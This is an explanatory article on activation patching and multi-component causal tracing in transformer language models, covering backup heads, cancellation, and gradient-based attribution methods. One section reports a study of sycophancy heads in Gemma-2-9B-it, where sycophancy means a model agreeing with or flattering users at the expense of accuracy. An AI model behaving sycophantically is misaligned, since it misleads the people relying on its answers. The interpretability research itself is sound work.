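# Multi-component causal tracing: finding sparse sets of model components that jointly drive a behaviour

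## Intervening on one component or on a set

Causal tracing is a family of experiments on neural networks. An experimenter runs a language model on a text, replaces some of the values it computes along the way, and measures how the output changes. If replacing the output of one part turns a right answer into a wrong one, that part helped cause the answer. Observing that the part is active whenever the model answers correctly would not show this. Researchers have used the method to look for where a model stores facts and which parts carry gender stereotypes. Much of this work tests one part at a time, whereas multi-component causal tracing searches for a small set of parts that jointly drive a behaviour.

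Activation patching has too many names. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) list interchange intervention, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis among them. They would rather drop "causal tracing", which some authors reserve for a variant that uses random noise. The term is still used, mostly as a synonym for activation patching. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how language models recover from corrupted inputs, applies the technique to both single token positions and whole groups of them.

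### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this architecture in terms of the residual stream, which is a running sum for each token position. The sum starts as the token's vector, and every part of the model takes the current sum as input and adds its output to that sum.

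Attention heads and MLP blocks are the two kinds of component that add to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a weight for the current position and each earlier one, with the weights summing to one, then adds a weighted mix of transformed vectors from those positions to the stream at the current position. An MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Ferrando and colleagues call each number that comes out of the non-linear function a "neuron". Each neuron scales one row of the second matrix, and the block's output is the sum of the scaled rows.

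After the last layer, a final matrix $W_U$ turns the stream at the last position into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A further function, the softmax, converts logits into probabilities. Because the final stream is a sum and the matrix is linear, the logits split into one term per part:

$$\text{logits} = \sum_{\text{heads}} (\text{head output})\,W_U + \sum_{\text{MLP blocks}} (\text{block output})\,W_U + (\text{token vector})\,W_U$$

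Direct contributions to the logits add up, but only exactly if the scale applied by the normalisation step before $W_U$ is held fixed. Total effects may not add up, because a head in layer 3 also changes the input of every head and MLP block above it, and how those respond can depend on whatever they learned in training. These responses are the main reason to test components in sets.

A component, in what follows, is any part that an experimenter can replace separately, whether a head, a neuron or a whole MLP block.

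### One patching experiment, step by step

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use a pair of prompts about landmarks. The clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", with the answer "Paris". The corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", with the answer "Rome". The replacement has the same number of tokens as the original, so that positions line up. The experiment takes three runs of the model:

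1. In the clean run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt, and the experimenter saves the output of every component of interest.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt, and the experimenter records its logits.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites one component's output with the value saved from the clean run. Everything after that component recomputes from the altered stream.

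The usual yardstick is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Zhang and Nanda normalise it so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery of the clean behaviour:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

In a hypothetical example, the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and −1 in the patched run, so the effect is 3/8, or about 0.38. "Rome" still has the higher logit, but patching one component has closed over a third of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs. Repeating the patched run for every component and averaging over many prompt pairs gives a map of single-component effects.

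The difference between the two cities' logits is a more useful measure than the probability of "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda point out that components add to logits, while probabilities depend on logits exponentially. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The logit difference also cancels any effect that raises both cities' logits equally. However, the model probably gives the wrong answer a high logit in the corrupted run, so a patch that merely damages the model can lower that logit and look like a recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the logits of the individual answers as well.

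The pair of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre traces how the model handles the landmark, and translating the English sentence into Italian traces how it handles the language. The experiment misses any component that does the same thing in both prompts, such as one that makes place names in general more likely, even if the model depends on it heavily.

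Many experiments in this literature use indirect object identification. In an example prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct continuation is "Mary". The logit difference is then the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" gives a corrupted prompt whose correct answer is "John". The experiments usually study GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads, which had 79.7% accuracy on the task in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

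### Noising, denoising and ablation

The landmark experiment puts clean values into a corrupted run. This is called denoising, and it tests whether the patched values are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts corrupted values into a clean run and tests whether the original values were necessary to keep the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. Patching a component in a late layer may restore the answer even if the component performed only the last step, because its saved clean value already contains the results of clean computation in all the layers below. "Sufficient" here therefore means sufficient given everything that went into the saved value.

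Researchers also replace values without a second prompt. Ablation is the general word for overwriting a component with something that carries no information about the task. The common variants differ in the replacement value and in the run that receives it:

| Technique | Replacement value | Run that receives it | Sign of an important component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | Value from the clean prompt | Corrupted prompt | Behaviour returns |
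| Noising, or resample ablation | Value from the corrupted prompt | Clean prompt | Behaviour breaks |
| Zero ablation | Zeros | Clean prompt | Behaviour breaks |
| Mean ablation | Average over a dataset | Clean prompt | Behaviour breaks |
| Gaussian noise patching | Value from the clean prompt | Clean prompt with random noise on its token vectors | Behaviour returns |

The choice of replacement value can change which components look important. Mean ablation is slightly easier to defend than zero ablation, because zero has no special meaning inside a transformer. Both remove everything a component carries, including information the experimenter never meant to study, and both can push the model into internal states that no real text would produce. Values from another real prompt are less likely to produce such states, and *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*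 (2023) prefers them for that reason. Zero ablation is still useful when no natural second prompt exists. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, uses noising by default and offers zero ablation for such cases, warning that zeros lie outside the model's normal range.

### Where the practice came from

The logic of these interventions comes from causal mediation analysis, which, as Judea Pearl formulated it in 2001, separates the routes by which a treatment produces an outcome. In his example, a drug gives some patients a headache, those patients take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug therefore has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is the mediator.

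In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied this to gender bias in language models, treating heads and neurons as mediators between prompt and output. In their worked example, the model was given "The nurse said that" and assigned a probability of about 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changed the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

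To measure the indirect effect through one neuron, they left "nurse" in the prompt, set that neuron to the value it takes when the prompt says "man", and measured the proportional change in the ratio again, which is effectively a patched run. To measure the direct effect, they changed "nurse" to "man" and held the neuron at its value for "nurse". An experimenter can run both interventions on the same sentence, which isn't possible with a patient in a clinical trial.

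Vig and colleagues tested sets of heads as well as single heads. They chose the sets in two ways: top-k selection, which takes the heads with the largest individual effects, and greedy selection, which repeatedly adds whichever head most increases the current set's effect. On WinoBias, a collection of sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two occupations, replacing ten heads of GPT-2 small matched the effect of replacing all 144 together. They also found that many heads reduce the effect when added to the set. The total for all 144 includes those reductions, so the match does not mean that the other 134 heads have no effect.

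### The set problem

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, give the search for a set a formal statement. Number the candidate components from 1 to N. A vector m has one entry per component, equal to 1 if the experimenter replaces that component and 0 if not. In the patched run, component i then outputs

$$\bar h_i = (1 - m_i)\, f_i(\bar g_i) + m_i\, h'_i$$

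where $h'_i$ is the value saved from the run on the other prompt, $f_i$ is the component's ordinary computation, and $\bar g_i$ is the input that reaches it in the patched run. An entry of 1 inserts the saved value. An entry of 0 leaves the component to compute as usual, but from an input that replacements further down may have altered.

For each of M prompts, the experimenter measures an effect $\ell_j(m)$. In a test of factual recall this could be the probability of the right answer before the replacement minus the probability after it. The task is to find the vector with the largest average effect:

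$$\max_{m \in \{0,1\}^N} L(m) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell_j(m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \le S$$

S is the size limit, which the user picks. With S = 1 the problem is ordinary causal tracing: test each component, keep the best. With a larger S, L(m) is a joint effect, and it can differ from the sum of the single-component effects. For two components i and j the discrepancy is

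$$L(\{i,j\}) - L(\{i\}) - L(\{j\})$$

and this is their interaction. If joint effects were always plain sums, the set problem would reduce to sorting: rank the components by single effect and take the top S, leaving out any with a negative effect. Everything difficult about the problem comes from the cases where they are not.

Trying every set is out of the question. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so S = 1 needs 144 tests. Pairs number 10,296, which is still manageable. Sets of exactly ten number

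$$\binom{144}{10} \approx 7.7 \times 10^{14}$$

and at a thousand sets per second, with every prompt included in that time, the search would last some 24,000 years. Neurons are far worse. Yan and colleagues count 9,216 of them in the same model, which gives about $1.2 \times 10^{33}$ sets of ten. They also show how the count grows in general. For a fixed S it grows like $N^S$, a polynomial in N. If S is a fixed share of N, it grows exponentially, and shares are what they use in their main experiments, from 10% to 40% of a model's heads. Any usable method has to test a vanishing fraction of the candidates and hope that the good sets are among them.

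N depends on what an author counts as a component, so figures from different papers are hard to compare. The 9,216 "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of each MLP block's output, times 12 layers, whereas Ferrando and colleagues use "neurons" for the values after the non-linear function. Authors also differ in what they overwrite in a head. Zhang and Nanda overwrite its output. Vig and colleagues, and later Yan and colleagues, overwrite its attention weights, which changes the positions the head draws from, but the content at those positions still comes from the current run.

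The objective gives a high score to a set of components if replacing them changes the output a lot while the rest of the model keeps running. A high score does not show that the set could produce the behaviour by itself. Testing that requires a separate experiment in which the rest of the model is ablated.

### Sets and circuits

In the strict sense, a circuit is a subgraph of the model, so it includes the connections through which components affect one another as well as the components themselves. The best-known example is in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which explains indirect object identification in GPT-2 small using 26 heads, grouped into 7 classes by role. Heimersheim and Nanda note that much of the literature uses the word more loosely, to mean a collection of components responsible for a behaviour, usually without claiming that it is the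 smallest one.

The difference matters when patching component A changes the answer and so does patching a later component, B. A may work only through B, or it may affect the output directly while B amplifies A's signal. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that ordinary patching does not distinguish these cases. Distinguishing them requires path patching, which sends A's replaced value to one chosen later component and the original value to all the others.

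Circuit discovery therefore tests connections. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a procedure that starts at the output, finds the incoming connections that matter, and repeats the test at the components those connections come from. There are many more connections to test than components. GPT-2 small has 9,504 possible connections between heads in different layers, before counting any that involve MLP blocks.

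Yan and colleagues defend the coarser target by arguing that their purpose differs from that of circuit work, which they describe as trying to recover a mechanism on a small hand-made task, often with a known answer to check against. They want to find the components that most affect a measure such as bias or factual accuracy over a whole dataset, where no reference circuit exists, so that those components can later be edited or fine-tuned. A correct list of components may be enough for that use.

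## How backup and dependence hide components from single tests

Testing components one at a time gives a correct list only if each component has the same effect whatever the others are doing. Heimersheim and Nanda use two logic gates to show how this can fail. Suppose components A and B both feed a later component C, and only C writes to the output. In an OR gate, C produces the right answer if either A or B has its clean value, while in an AND gate it does so only if both do.

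| Value of A | Value of B | OR gate | AND gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Right | Right |
| Corrupted | Clean | Right | Wrong |
| Clean | Corrupted | Right | Wrong |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | Wrong | Wrong |

Noising starts from the top row and corrupts A, B or both. Denoising starts from the bottom row and restores them. If 1 stands for the whole difference between a right and a wrong answer, the effects are:

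| Experiment | Effect in the OR gate | Effect in the AND gate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise A alone, or B alone | 0 | 1 |
| Noise both | 1 | 1 |
| Denoise A alone, or B alone | 1 | 0 |
| Denoise both | 1 | 1 |

Noising one component at a time misses components A and B if they form an OR gate, and denoising one at a time misses them if they form an AND gate. Heimersheim and Nanda expect OR gates where components run in parallel and back each other up, and AND gates where a later head depends on an earlier one.

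Under noising, backup also makes the joint damage larger than the sum of the single damages, and dependence makes it smaller. Noising both parts of the OR gate does damage of 1, although the single damages add up to 0. Noising both parts of the AND gate also does damage of 1, but the single damages add up to 2.

Running both kinds of patching finds every component in these two gates, but it doesn't work in general. Suppose C needs any two of three components to be clean. Noising one component leaves two clean, and denoising one leaves only one clean, so neither patch has an effect. Patching the components one at a time in both directions therefore finds none of them, even though all three matter.

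Real components are rarely perfect gates, but an ordinary non-linear function can come close. Take a hypothetical neuron with the value

$$\sigma(6a + 6b - 3)$$

where a and b are 1 if A and B are clean and 0 if they are corrupted, and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. The neuron's value is about 1.00 with both inputs clean, 0.95 with one and 0.05 with neither. Noising one input costs 0.05, while noising both costs 0.95, which is close to an OR gate. If the constant is −9 instead of −3, the three values are 0.95, 0.05 and 0.00, which is close to an AND gate. The constant stands for everything else that feeds the neuron. If that changes from prompt to prompt, the same two components can back each other up on one prompt and depend on each other on the next.

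### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers knew about the OR problem long before interpretability research began. Under the counterfactual account of causation, which David Lewis formalised in 1973, an effect depends on a cause if the effect would not have happened without the cause. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability researchers have adopted this account together with its known weaknesses. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would have shattered without either one of the rocks, so by the counterfactual test neither rock broke it. This is called overdetermination. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would otherwise have shattered the bottle a moment later, her rock preempts his.

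Preemption and overdetermination call for different searches. In a model with preemption, a backup component contributes little until the main one is gone. Mueller expects single ablations to find the main component and miss the backup. The experimenter can then find the backup by ablating the main component and testing the rest again. With overdetermination, ablating either component alone has no noticeable effect, so the experimenter may have to search over sets from the start.

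The bottle breaks even if Suzy never throws, so checking only whether it breaks doesn't reveal her rock's role either. Likewise, single ablation reveals the main component only if the backup doesn't fully compensate for its loss.

It is unclear how often networks contain true overdetermination. Mueller points out that engineers can prune networks, or train smaller copies of them, without losing much performance, which suggests a lot of redundancy. Individual ablations seem to point the same way. In 2019, Michel and colleagues removed the 144 heads of BERT, an earlier language model, one at a time and found that most contributed little, as Kadem and Zheng (2026) recount in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. But a head with a small single effect may be either useless or useful and backed up, and only a joint test can distinguish the two.

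Mueller concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push towards the same answer, their contributions usually add up, so each has some measurable effect. Wang and colleagues also doubt that training would produce exact duplicates. They think redundancy is more likely to appear when an experimenter studies a narrow slice of what the model learned. This fits Mueller's hypothetical example, in which one neuron responds to geography and another to political terms, but both raise the scores of country names. The two may look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions, but more varied prompts could reveal their different roles.

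Even a measurable effect can fall below the cut-off that a researcher sets for including a component. A cut-off keeps the search manageable, but Mueller argues that the components it misses may not be random. If models encode some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others, single tests will keep missing the components that drive the more redundantly encoded behaviours.

### Components that cancel

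Opposition between components causes a different kind of error. Suppose component A adds 2 to the logit difference, and a later component D reads A's output and subtracts 70% of it, leaving a net contribution of 0.6. Ablating A removes its 2 but also leaves D with nothing to subtract, so the logit difference falls by only 0.6, less than a third of what A writes. Ablating D raises the logit difference by 1.4. The two single effects therefore add up to an increase of 0.8, but ablating both components lowers the logit difference by 0.6.

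Opposing components also make it hard to tell whether a set of components is complete. Heimersheim and Nanda describe how a set with half of the helpful components and none of the opposing ones can match the full model's performance. They regard this problem as unsolved. One proposed remedy is to penalise any change in the model's output, whether it helps or hurts the right answer, but this also penalises changes unrelated to the task.

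A component's effects can cancel out if it affects the output by two routes. Mueller borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker survives because of ducking, and ducks because of the boulder, but would also have survived without the boulder. An experimenter who removes the boulder and checks only whether the hiker lives will conclude that the boulder had no effect.

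Measuring only the final answer can therefore leave gaps in an explanation. For example, Pythia 70M, a small language model, can continue a numbered list. Marks and colleagues traced this ability to features, which are patterns of activity that a separately trained network extracts from the model. One feature in layer 3 promoted the next item in a sequence, but nothing in their circuit fed into it. Mueller repeated the search, measuring that feature's activity instead of the final logits. The new circuit contained detectors for particular numbers, which fed detectors for sequences of numbers, which fed detectors for increasing sequences. Such a search also adds more components to explain, some of them specific to the dataset, such as a group of features that responded to numbers inside citation brackets.

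### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues came across backup components in 2022 while checking whether they had missed anything. They were studying indirect object identification, in which GPT-2 small should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the mean logit difference between the correct and incorrect names was 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

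The researchers worked backwards from the output. Using path patching, they replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits with its value from a sentence containing three unrelated names. Replacing the contributions of three heads in layers 9 and 10 greatly reduced the logit difference, while replacing those of two heads in layers 10 and 11 greatly increased it. They then searched for the heads that influenced the first three, and repeated the search back to the early layers. Together the heads identify the names in the sentence, rule out the repeated one and output the remaining name.

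The table lists the seven classes, with "Mary" as the right answer. The last column comes from knockouts inside the circuit, with every head outside it ablated. All 26 heads scored 2.62 in this series, but the main text implies 3.10 for the same circuit, so these figures are safer to compare with one another than with the full model's 3.56.

| Class | Heads | Role | Circuit's logit difference without the class |
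|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Record at the token after the first "John" that "John" came before it | 1.31 |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Detect that "John" has appeared before | 0.60 |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the repeat by another route, using the previous token heads | 0.97 |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" | 0.24 |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output | 2.11 |
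| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to | 4.07 |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over copying when the name movers are gone | 0.81, with six of the eight and all name movers removed |

Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages over sentences with three unrelated names, and the model's logit difference fell by only 5%. These heads had seemed central to the circuit. On average they gave 59% of their attention to the correct name, and they copied whatever name they attended to. In a test of copying, each put the input name among its five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

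Wang and colleagues repeated the path patching with the name movers still knocked out. Heads that had barely affected the answer before now contributed the most to it. They labelled eight of these heads "backup name movers", choosing ones that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, a cut-off they call arbitrary. Four of the eight behaved much like name movers. The other four varied, and two of them attended equally to both names and copied both.

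The knockout also changed the two negative name movers. One lowered the right answer's lead by less, and the other began to raise it. The 5% figure therefore reflects both heads that started helping and heads that hindered less. Testing the eight backup heads in the intact model would have given little reason to include them. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) re-measured the heads and likewise found that interaction suppresses the backups' single effects.

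The knockouts inside the circuit show that a head's apparent value depends on the order of removal. Removing one name mover lowered the logit difference from 2.62 to 2.26, and removing a second lowered it to 1.91. Removing the third raised it to 2.11, so an experimenter who tested that head after the other two would have classed it as harmful. Removing six backup heads one at a time then lowered the logit difference at every step, to 0.81.

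Interactions were stronger in some pairs of heads than in others. Removing the two previous token heads separately lowered the score by 0.34 and 0.87, and removing them together lowered it by 1.31, close to the sum of the separate effects, 1.21. Removing the two negative name movers separately raised the score by 0.51 and 0.65, while removing both raised it by 1.45, about a quarter more than the sum.

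A larger discrepancy involves the MLP blocks, which Wang and colleagues left out of the circuit. Knocking out any one of the eleven blocks after the first left the model performing well. Knocking out all eleven together brought the logit difference down to −1.1, so the model favoured the wrong name, which the single knockouts did not predict. The blocks may back one another up, eleven small contributions may add up to a large one, or replacing so much of the model with averages may damage it in ways unrelated to the task.

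### Self-repair in other models

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused the backup heads. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step, which could train the remaining parts to compensate for missing ones. They did not know whether the effect existed outside the one task they studied.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation in language models trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. They ablated layers while the models recalled facts and measured how much each layer contributed to the logit of the most likely next token. When they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated, which they named the Hydra effect. Most layers were only loosely coupled, and ablating one changed the behaviour of only a few later layers. This should make it easier to search for sets,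 because a component that interacts with only a few others leaves fewer combinations to check.

Backup restores only part of the lost contribution, about 0.7 of it according to the figure Heimersheim and Nanda take from this work. If a component adds X to the correct logit, ablating it then lowers that logit by about 0.3X, which is usually still large enough to notice. They conclude that backup makes important components less visible without hiding them completely. However, it can still distort a ranking by single effect, because a component that adds 1.0 and has a backup scores about the same as one that adds 0.3 and has none. The backup itself may not appear in the ranking at all.

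McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLP blocks push down the score of the most likely token. Compensation after an ablation can therefore come from a counterweight that subtracts less, as well as from a spare component that starts to contribute. In the earlier example, D was a counterweight, which subtracted 70% of what A wrote. The net loss from ablating A was only 30% of A's contribution, although D never replaced A's function. The two kinds of compensation can be the same size, but an experimenter can distinguish them by comparing what the later component writes before and after the ablation. A spare component belongs in a set meant to remove the behaviour completely, but a counterweight does not, because ablating it too would help preserve the behaviour.

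In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) also study how later components compensate for an ablated one. Some apparent repair needs no specialised component, because the normalisation step before the logits divides the residual stream by its overall size. If removing a head shrinks the stream by 5%, this division makes every remaining contribution about 5.3% larger. If the other components add 3 to the logit difference, the rescaling alone restores about 0.16, with no backup head to find.

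### Pairs of sycophancy heads

More recent experiments have compared the damage from ablating components together with the damage from ablating them one at a time. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. They tested Gemma-2-9B-it, which is much larger than GPT-2 small. They used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to generate 948 situations involving social pressure, and instructed Gemma to respond to them as different characters. One was warm and accommodating, one flattered people for social gain, and one gave way to avoid conflict. They ablated heads by setting their outputs to zero and measured the damage as KL divergence, which compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without the ablation and is zero if they are identical.

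For the accommodating character, they ablated six pairs of heads. For each pair, they divided the damage from ablating both heads together by the sum of the damage from ablating each head alone. L22H9 means head 9 in layer 22.

| Pair | Joint damage | Sum of single damages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| L22H9 and L22H3 | 0.032 | 0.018 | 1.74 |
| L26H6 and L22H9 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 1.51 |
| L26H6 and L22H3 | 0.015 | 0.011 | 1.43 |
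| L22H9 and L18H5 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.28 |
| L22H10 and L22H11 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.24 |
| L22H3 and L18H5 | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.16 |

Jain and colleagues call the first three pairs synergistic, meaning that the heads cooperate, and the last three redundant, meaning that the heads can substitute for one another. The OR and AND tables suggest the opposite interpretation. If two heads back each other up, ablating either one alone does little and ablating both does a lot, so the ratio should be above 1. If both heads are needed, ablating either one alone already does most of the damage, so the ratio falls below 1.

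The three low ratios don't fit simple dependence either. If two heads are both essential and nothing else affects the result, ablating both does as much damage as ablating one, so the ratio is 0.5. A ratio below 0.5 means that ablating the pair does less damage than ablating its more damaging member alone. For L22H10 and L22H11, ablating at least one of the heads by itself must do damage of 0.0095 or more, yet ablating both does only 0.004. Ablating the other head therefore undoes part of the damage, which looks more like cancellation than backup.

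The measure may also create these ratios without any interaction at all. For a small change δ in the logits, KL divergence is roughly half the variance of δ, weighted by the model's probabilities for each token. If two heads change the logits by δ₁ and δ₂, and the changes simply add, then

$$KL_{\text{joint}} \approx KL_1 + KL_2 + \text{Cov}(\delta_1, \delta_2)$$

Two equal changes in the same direction give a ratio of 2, unrelated changes give 1, and equal changes in opposite directions give 0. All six measured ratios lie between 0 and 2, so the pair ablations are compatible with heads that neither back each other up nor depend on each other, but only push the output in similar or opposite directions. Measuring the same pairs by logit difference would avoid this problem, because contributions that add in the logits also add in that measure.

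Larger groups gave similarly uneven results. For the accommodating character, ablating the six highest-priority heads together caused damage of 0.006, about 18% of the sum of the damages from ablating each head alone. Ablating a group of ten caused damage of 0.070, or 96% of the sum. For the flattering character, the shares were 17% and 148%. The ratio for one group did not reliably predict the ratio for another, even within the same model and behaviour. Ablating the ten heads together did only 4.4% as much damage as zeroing a full layer's output in the accommodating case, and 1.6% in the flattering one.

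## The case for ranking components one at a time

The simplest way to choose a set of components from single-component tests is top-k selection. The experimenter patches each of the N components alone, ranks them by effect, and takes the top S, then patches those S together to check the result. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, this takes 145 patched runs per prompt, while testing every set of ten heads would take about 770 trillion.

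One ranking also works for every size limit, because the top ten heads are the first half of the top twenty. A search for the largest joint effect may have to start again whenever S changes. Backup, dependence and cancellation can distort a ranking, but the case for ranking holds as long as those distortions are usually small near the top of the list and the joint test exposes the exceptions.

### Replacing patched runs with a gradient

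Yan and colleagues object that top-k selection needs at least one forward run per component on every sample. That is practical for heads but not for neurons. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count each neuron at each token position separately, which gives Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model, 2.7 billion components on a 1,024-token prompt. At a thousand runs a second, one prompt would take a month.

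Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all these effects at once. Let a be a component's value in the clean run and a′ its value in the corrupted run. Let M(a) be the output measure as a function of that value, with everything downstream recomputing as usual. Noising the component measures M(a′) − M(a). A first-order Taylor expansion around the clean value gives

$$M(a') = M(a) + (a' - a)^\top \nabla_a M(a) + \text{remainder}$$

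and dropping the remainder leaves

$$\text{effect} \approx (a' - a)^\top \nabla_a M(a)$$

The effect is roughly the change in activation multiplied by the gradient. Two forward passes give the activations a and a′ for every component, and one backward pass gives every gradient, so the compute required barely depends on the number of components N.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied the formula to connections between components. Its method, edge attribution patching (EAP), scores every connection and keeps the k with the largest absolute scores. On average across three tasks with known circuits, EAP recovered the known connections better than a procedure that uses real patches.

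EAP achieves this success even though its estimates can be inaccurate. On a small model that completes Python docstrings, Syed and colleagues compared the estimated effects with exact ones and found an R² of only 0.27. For the worst outlier, they moved the activation gradually from its clean to its corrupted value and plotted the output measure. The plot curved, so a straight line drawn from the clean end overshot the exact effect. They advise using EAP to discard most connections, then testing the rest with real patches.

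### When the gradient is flat

Overshooting does little harm if real patches follow, because they expose an overrated component. An underrated component may never get a real patch. Suppose, hypothetically, that a component affects the logit difference through

$$M(a) = 4\,\sigma(a)$$

where σ is the logistic function, and that a is 6 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. An exact patch lowers M from 3.99 to 0.48, an effect of −3.51. But at a = 6 the curve is nearly flat, with a slope of about 0.01, and the change in activation is −8. Attribution patching therefore estimates an effect of −0.08, which is over 40 times too small. This is the saturation problem.

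Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, address it with integrated gradients, a technique that other researchers had developed to measure which input tokens matter. Instead of the slope at one point, it uses the average of the slopes at m points on the line from the corrupted to the clean value:

$$\text{effect} \approx (a' - a)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} M'\!\left(a' + \tfrac{k}{m}(a - a')\right)$$

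Hanna and colleagues use m = 5. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of how steering a model's internal values changes its refusals, moves each point to the middle of its interval, which reduces the error at no extra cost. In the hypothetical case the estimates are:

| Method | Slope used | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patch | None | −3.51 |
| Gradient at the clean value | 0.01 | −0.08 |
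| Five gradients at the ends of the intervals | 0.39 | −3.11 |
| Five gradients at the midpoints | 0.44 | −3.55 |

The published method, EAP-IG, blends the token vectors of the two prompts instead of a single component's activation. The same five blended inputs can therefore be used to score all 32,491 connections that Hanna and colleagues count in GPT-2 small. But blending the inputs also changes activations in the rest of the model, so the average gradient does not converge on the effect of changing one connection in an otherwise clean run, however many steps are used. In line with this, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's errors against exact patching were not consistently smaller than EAP's, although its scores correlated more closely with the exact ones, at above 0.8 on every task.

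This departure from exact patching may actually help with backup. Take the neuron σ(6a + 6b − 3) from the OR-gate example, where noising one input costs 0.05 and noising both costs 0.95. If both inputs fall from 1 to 0 in step as the prompts blend, integrated gradients give a the score

$$\int_0^1 6\,\sigma'(12t - 3)\,dt = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\sigma(9) - \sigma(-3)\right] \approx 0.48$$

and b the same. The two scores add up to the joint effect, so the ranking includes a pair that exact single patches nearly miss.

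Something like this may partly explain why EAP-IG sometimes beat exact scores. When GPT-2 small had to name the category a word belongs to, a version of EAP-IG found a circuit that matched the full model's performance, and neither circuit built from exact patching scores did. Hanna and colleagues suspect instead that the EAP-IG circuit did well because it left out important heads that lower performance.

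That version measured KL divergence from the clean output. Plain EAP cannot use this metric because the divergence is at its minimum, zero, in the clean run, so every gradient there is zero. Computing gradients on blended inputs avoids the problem.

By 2026 researchers routinely used EAP-IG. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) uses it to find the connections behind a model's inflated statements of confidence, and *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) uses it to choose where to edit a model's knowledge. Both describe plain EAP as the activation times the gradient, without subtracting the corrupted value. That product estimates the effect of zero ablation, so its scores are not comparable with those of Syed and colleagues. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that EAP and EAP-IG both require a corrupted prompt that lines up with the clean one.

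### What a gradient ranking misses

Kramár and colleagues treat attribution patching as a filter. They rank all components by estimated effect, then work down the list with exact patches. A component that ranks too high wastes one run, but the search misses any that rank too low. They therefore looked for causes of these false negatives, found two, and corrected for both in a variant called AtP\*.

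Saturated attention is one cause of error in gradient-based estimates. A head computes its attention weights by comparing a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each position, then applying a softmax. If nearly all the weight already falls on one position, a tiny change in the query has little effect on the weights, even when swapping in the query from another prompt may change them completely. AtP\* recomputes the attention weights exactly after each swap and uses the gradient only for the steps that follow. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. In one test on Pythia-12B, this change accounted for most of the improvement on attention components.

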